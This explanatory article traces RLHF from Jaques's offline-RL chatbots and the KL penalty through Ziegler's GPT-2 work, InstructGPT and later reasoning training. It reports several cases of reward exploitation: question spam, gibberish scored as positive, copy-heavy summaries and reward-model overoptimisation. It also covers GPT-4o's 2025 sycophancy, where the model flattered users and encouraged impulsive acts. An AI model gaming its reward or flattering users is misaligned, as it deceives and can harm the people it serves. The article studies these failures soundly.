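Most of these signals come from users' behaviour and, like the clicks at eBay, require no extra effort from them. But the researchers chose the signals partly on the basis of psychological research, and nobody had told them that a laugh or a long reply meant a good conversation. The last measurement doesn't depend on the user, since a chatbot can earn the reward just by including a question word and a question mark.

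### Why offline Q-learning overvalues untried words

The chatbots had a vocabulary of 20,000 words, and in most contexts the log contains outcomes for only one or a few of them. The network's values for the rest are guesses. Q-learning then takes the maximum of all these estimates, which tends to be an overestimate. If every word were really worth 0 and the estimates had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 20,000 estimates would be about 4 on average. This maximum becomes part of the target for the preceding word, so the error spreads.

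Online learning partly corrects this problem because the policy can output the overrated word, receive a lower reward than estimated, and lower its estimate. A policy that learns offline cannot test the word, so it can keep overestimating the reward.

KL control counters this by penalizing words to which the starting model assigns low probability. The log-sum-exp in Ψ-learning also helps, because a small error in one word's estimate affects the target only in proportion to that word's probability. Jaques and colleagues also estimated future values five times, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time, and used the lowest estimate.

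### What the users thought

The researchers put the new policies online and recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who gave 718 ratings. After at least three turns of conversation with a chatbot, they rated its quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35. Ordinary offline Q-learning scored 11.91, KL control with Q-learning 13.98, and KL control with Ψ-learning 14.67. The policies with KL control did significantly better than those without it, but the difference between Q-learning and Ψ-learning with KL control was well within the margin of error.

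The policy without the KL penalty pursued the rewards that were easiest to get. It asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 words, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The policies with KL control wrote more realistic sentences and became noticeably more cheerful and polite, presumably because users in the log had responded well to that.

The researchers also trained a separate policy on each signal, with KL control and Ψ-learning, to see which signals were useful. The signals included the up and down votes that users could give to individual replies.

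| Reward | Total rating |
|---|---|
| Positive sentiment in the user's reply | 15.40 |
| Asking questions | 14.71 |
| Words typed by the user | 13.70 |
| Improvement in the user's mood | 13.60 |
| Length of conversation | 13.57 |
| Users' votes | 13.00 |
| User's laughter | 12.98 |
| Similarity in meaning | 12.43 |

The reward for questions, which the unpenalised policy had exploited crudely, produced the second-best chatbot here. The researchers concluded that implicit signals such as sentiment are a more scalable source of feedback than votes, which users rarely gave. The evidence for this is modest, because each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 to 2 points and, with eight rewards to compare, some of the gap between the highest score and the score for votes could be luck.

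A footnote in the 2019 paper reports that the new policies drew more positive reactions from users than the starting model did, but did not get better quality ratings. The paper gives no quality score for the starting model. The appendix to a follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), gives it as 18.59, almost four points above the best result of KL control with the combined reward, a gap that the footnote understates.

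### More data, similar results

For the follow-up, Jaques and colleagues collected about three times as much conversation, 45,179 pairs after removing profanities and invalid messages. They also chose the rewards more carefully, computing about 30 candidate signals and keeping those that were higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones. Conversation length failed this test. Eighty workers then gave 600 ratings, this time after at least six turns.

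| Training | 2019 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| Offline Q-learning | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| Q-learning with KL control | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| Ψ-learning with KL control | 14.67 | 11.30 |

The main experiment in 2020 used a simpler starting model, so results can be compared only within a column. In both columns, KL control repaired much of the damage that offline Q-learning did, but users still preferred the chatbot that had learned from no feedback.

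The biggest gap in 2020 was in diversity, where the starting model scored 4.05 and the two policies with KL control scored 2.65 and 2.30. The policies' replies were more repetitive, both within a reply and across a conversation. Jaques and colleagues suspected that the log was too small and that the policies had narrowed to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards in it. The theory only describes the best policy for a given c, so these results don't contradict it. Both studies report a single setting, c = 2, and a larger value would have kept the policies closer to the starting model. Training may also never have come near the optimum.

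The advantage of sentiment over votes also disappeared. A policy trained on users' votes scored 14.53, and one trained on their sentiment scored 14.40. The best single reward, at 15.48, was a penalty for repetition, which is calculated only from the chatbot's own words. The paper still maintains that implicit signals outperform votes, but its total ratings give little support for this.

With KL control, the rewards led the policies to draw more positive sentiment and laughter from users than the starting model did, but the same group of users rated the policies lower. This is a milder form of reward exploitation than asking a question every turn, and harder to notice because the text looks normal. The researchers acknowledged that their rewards were not enough to improve the ratings and probably didn't cover everything that makes a conversation good.

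### Thumbs up at ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI had a related problem on a much larger scale. It released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the update had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

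The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

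The votes on Jaques's website had been too rare to learn much from. ChatGPT had plenty of users to vote, but people may approve of a reply that does them no good. OpenAI's tests of a new model before release had the same weakness. The model appeared to be popular in a small user trial, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. A KL penalty offers limited protection against this kind of failure, because a flattering reply can be plausible text.

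## What did Ziegler and colleagues combine in 2019, and what did later systems keep?

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues combined two techniques that earlier systems had used separately: a KL penalty, as in Jaques's chatbots, and a reward model, as in the translation systems that learned from student raters. They applied both to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters that OpenAI had trained on web pages.

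Ziegler and colleagues gave the model four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, either in a positive tone or with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and to summarise posts from the forum site Reddit. The Reddit dataset is called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), after the label that users put on their own summaries.

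### The procedure

For each input, GPT-2 writes four outputs and a labeller picks the best. Offering four makes better use of the time the labeller spends reading the input. The reward model starts as another copy of GPT-2, with a new final layer that produces a single number. Training fits it to the labellers' choices by minimising the average of

loss = −log [exp r(x, y_b) / Σᵢ exp r(x, yᵢ)]

where x is the input, the yᵢ are the four outputs and y_b is the one the labeller picked. The fraction is the probability that the reward model gives to the labeller's choice. With two outputs instead of four, it is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the chosen text has a predicted reward of 1 and the others have 0, the probability is e/(e + 3) ≈ 0.48 and the loss is 0.74. A model that rates all four equally has a loss of 1.39. (Ziegler and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign. Minimising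 that version would teach the reward model to contradict the labellers.)

The policy then trains on the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where π is the policy and ρ the starting model. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the second term equals β times the KL divergence. Suppose an output has a predicted reward of 2, β is 0.1, and the policy is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times likelier to write it than the starting model was. The penalty is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which leaves a net reward of 1.

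The training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of policy gradient that limits how much each update can change the probabilities of the sampled words. This limit is relative to the policy that generated the latest samples, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty discourages this by penalising distance from a fixed starting model.

The policy wrote about 2 million outputs in training, and the reward model scored them. Labellers supplied at most 60,000 choices per task.

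### Changing the style of a text

The style tasks needed only 5,000 choices. Labellers preferred the tuned model to the original in 88% of cases for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Models tuned on 20,000 choices were hardly better, and collecting the choices during training rather than before it made no clear difference.

For comparison, the researchers trained another policy using an existing network that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative to supply the reward. Labellers preferred the policy trained on human choices 77% of the time. The comparison policy sometimes put remarks that belonged in a review into a story, such as "You should read it again."

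Ziegler and colleagues also used the review network to test the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the policy produced gibberish that the network scored as 99.97% positive. It continued different passages with the same string, which began "! These These These sound flowed instantly". They then tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many outputs, and the text was more varied but still gibberish. Unlike the KL penalty, the bonus doesn't depend on the starting model's probabilities.

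A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write what labellers liked least. This would usually produce incoherent text, but the same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy stayed close to natural language. The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit continuations as very bad, and the policy soon wrote only such text, whatever the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after it had finished. They suggested that labellers should be able to stop a run, much as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord when they see a fault.

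### Summaries that copied

For the summaries, the researchers mostly collected labellers' choices during training and retrained the reward model as the policy changed. In the final tests, three labellers judged each pair of summaries and the majority decided.

| Model trained on 60,000 choices, compared with | Wins on TL;DR | Wins on CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained on human summaries | 97% | 80% |
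| Human reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Same method, choices collected offline | 64% | 65% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model's summaries apparently beat those written by people, yet lost to a copy of the first three sentences. The model itself had learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail. Its copying was selective, though. About 28% of its Reddit summaries began with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% did so when the post opened with a word such as "hello" or "so".

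Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, and the source supported every statement in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. For the model trained on human summaries, the counts were only 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names.

Labellers also preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the human references, 97% of the time on TL;DR and 89% on CNN/Daily Mail, which accuracy alone doesn't explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were mainly checking whether a summary was copied, as a quick way to make sure it was accurate. The instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying.

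The agreement figures fit this explanation. On TL;DR, labellers agreed with each other 46% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time, but a labeller and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. The labellers seem to have shared a standard with each other but not with the researchers, although the 38% figure has a margin of error of 5 points. Some of the reference summaries were also poor. For example, one Reddit user summarised a long, heartfelt post about a musician as "Emma music gud yes very love magic".

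### What was new

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues also trained summarisers on human judgements, using 2,500 news summaries that crowd workers had rated for an earlier study. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of only 0.29 with these ratings. A reward model built on BERT, a pretrained language network, reached 0.51 on summaries it had not trained on. Böhm and colleagues converted the ratings into pairwise preferences, which worked slightly better than predicting the ratings themselves.

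Böhm and colleagues then trained the same summariser once with the learned reward and once with ROUGE. Training with the learned reward lowered ROUGE-1 from 40.9 to 39.2, but readers preferred the resulting summaries for 75% of the articles and the ROUGE-trained summariser's for 15%. The test covered only 20 articles and three readers, but it directly compared a learned reward with the usual formula for scoring summaries, a comparison Ziegler and colleagues did not make. Böhm and colleagues describe no KL penalty. Their policy only selected sentences, which a separate, fixed network reworded, so it had little opportunity to produce gibberish.

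| Study | Human signal | Reward model | KL penalty | Large pretrained model | Feedback during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokolov and colleagues, 2016 | Simulated scores and preferences | No | No | No | Simulated |
| Jaques and colleagues, 2017 | None | No | Yes | No | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated ratings | No | No | No | Simulated |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 (robots and games) | Choices between clips | Yes | No | No | Yes |
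| Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018 (eBay) | Star ratings and clicks | For ratings | No | No | No |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018 (students) | Ratings and comparisons | Yes | No | No | No |
| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | Reactions in conversation | No | Yes | No | No |
| Böhm and colleagues, 2019 | Existing ratings | Yes | No | In the reward model | No |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Choices among four texts | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some runs |

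Ziegler and colleagues therefore introduced few new parts, but no earlier study in the table combines a KL penalty with a reward model trained on human judgements, and none uses a large pretrained language model as the policy.

Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they followed both of Jaques's papers in using a KL constraint, and Christiano and colleagues in asking people to choose between outputs. They cited the earlier translation studies, by Nguyen and colleagues and by Kreutzer with student raters, only as related work, although those studies resemble their method.

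### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

OpenAI's next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), kept the reward model, PPO and the KL penalty, but changed how the researchers worked with labellers. Ziegler and colleagues had found online collection difficult, partly because a careless worker's choices could reach the reward model before anyone noticed, and they recommended collecting choices in batches. The 2020 team did this. They also trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs of summaries, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

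When Stiennon and colleagues tested copied sentences on TL;DR, they did poorly, which supports the earlier suspicion about the labellers. But the researchers had also filtered the dataset for quality, so the two results aren't directly comparable. On news articles, labellers still preferred the first three sentences to the human references. The researchers checked these judgements and generally agreed with them, so the labellers of 2019 may have been right about the news summaries.

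The new policies also started from a model trained on human summaries. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the Reddit references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on examples. Longer summaries accounted for part of the improvement.

Stiennon and colleagues credited the KL penalty to Jaques's 2019 paper and tested what happens as the penalty gets weaker. Some optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the predicted reward kept rising while labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people thought were worse.

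In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a wide range of requests from OpenAI's customers. They wrote that their methodology followed Ziegler and Stiennon. Contractors first wrote example answers, which the researchers used to fine-tune GPT-3. Labellers then ranked four to nine outputs for each request, giving 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used PPO to train the policy on its scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Labellers preferred the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

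Even with the KL penalty, InstructGPT lost some ability on standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers recovered much of it by mixing in next-word training on the kind of data originally used to train GPT-3, which was similar to the mixed objective of Paulus and colleagues. They could also repeat the cycle of feedback and training, but most of their comparisons used outputs from models that had not yet been trained with a reward.

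Ouyang and colleagues described earlier work on dialogue and translation, including Jaques's 2019 paper and a 2018 paper by Kreutzer, as an influence on this line of research. This is weaker evidence of influence than the specific credit for the KL penalty, because their list of studies with human feedback includes one by Bahdanau and colleagues, even though its rewards came from reference translations.

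### Is the reinforcement learning necessary?

Korbak and colleagues pointed out that the formula for the best policy under KL control has the same form as Bayes' rule, which combines a prior probability with new evidence. The starting model supplies the prior and the reward supplies the evidence.

This interpretation separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it. A poor policy may result from a bad reward or from training that ended before the policy reached the target. Ziegler and colleagues had seen the second problem in their experiments with the review network, where the policy's reward was still well below the best achievable after 2 million outputs. Longer training closed most of the gap.

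Korbak and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for language models. Maximising reward without a penalty ruins the text, and some methods that aim directly at a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning. They acknowledged that their account gives little guidance on practical settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which the penalty produced higher predicted reward than stopping training at the same KL divergence, but no higher true reward.

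*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) kept the KL penalty but replaced PPO with simpler policy gradient methods. Julia Kreutzer co-wrote the paper, which cites her 2017 translation study and Nguyen and colleagues for the bandit approach of treating a whole output as one action. PPO treats each word as a separate action and needs a critic. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that a pretrained model does not need this because it already concentrates its probability on a few plausible words. In their experiments, PPO's limit on updates took effect less than 5% of the time.

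Their best method samples several outputs for the same input, and each output's baseline is the average reward of the others. If four outputs have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the baseline for the last is 2, so its update has a weight of 4.

| Training method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient, running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
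| Policy gradient, baseline from three other outputs | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

These are win rates against texts from the datasets, judged by GPT-4 rather than people. The largest gap may exaggerate PPO's weakness, because that run, with the Llama model, may have gone wrong. Its answers averaged only 16.5 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 47 and 61 for the two simpler methods.

### Does current training keep the KL penalty?

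Whether later systems keep the penalty for moving away from the starting model depends largely on where the reward comes from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as typical when the reward is a model of human preferences, because the policy might otherwise exploit that model's errors. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, also includes the starting model in its loss.

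Many recent systems train on problems whose answers a program can check, especially in mathematics, and several of these have dropped the KL penalty. A correct answer is harder to fake than a high score from a reward model, which probably makes the penalty less necessary. *DAPO* (2025), an open system for training models to reason, omits the penalty, and *UloRL* (2025) followed it in doing so. DAPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, much as Ahmadian and colleagues did, but it keeps a limit on updates like PPO's. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that the best strength of the penalty varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

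Removing the penalty can damage other abilities. *APO* (2025) found that models that process images and text learned to reason faster when trained without it, but did consistently worse on general tests. Their reasoning also began to deteriorate later in training. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found relatively little difference when it removed the penalty from a small model's training, but it tested only mathematics.

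Some researchers keep a penalty but no longer measure it from the original model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a penalty measured from the policy at the start of each round of training. These penalties limit sudden changes, as PPO does, but over many rounds the policy can still move far from the original model, which Jaques and Ziegler wanted it to stay close to.
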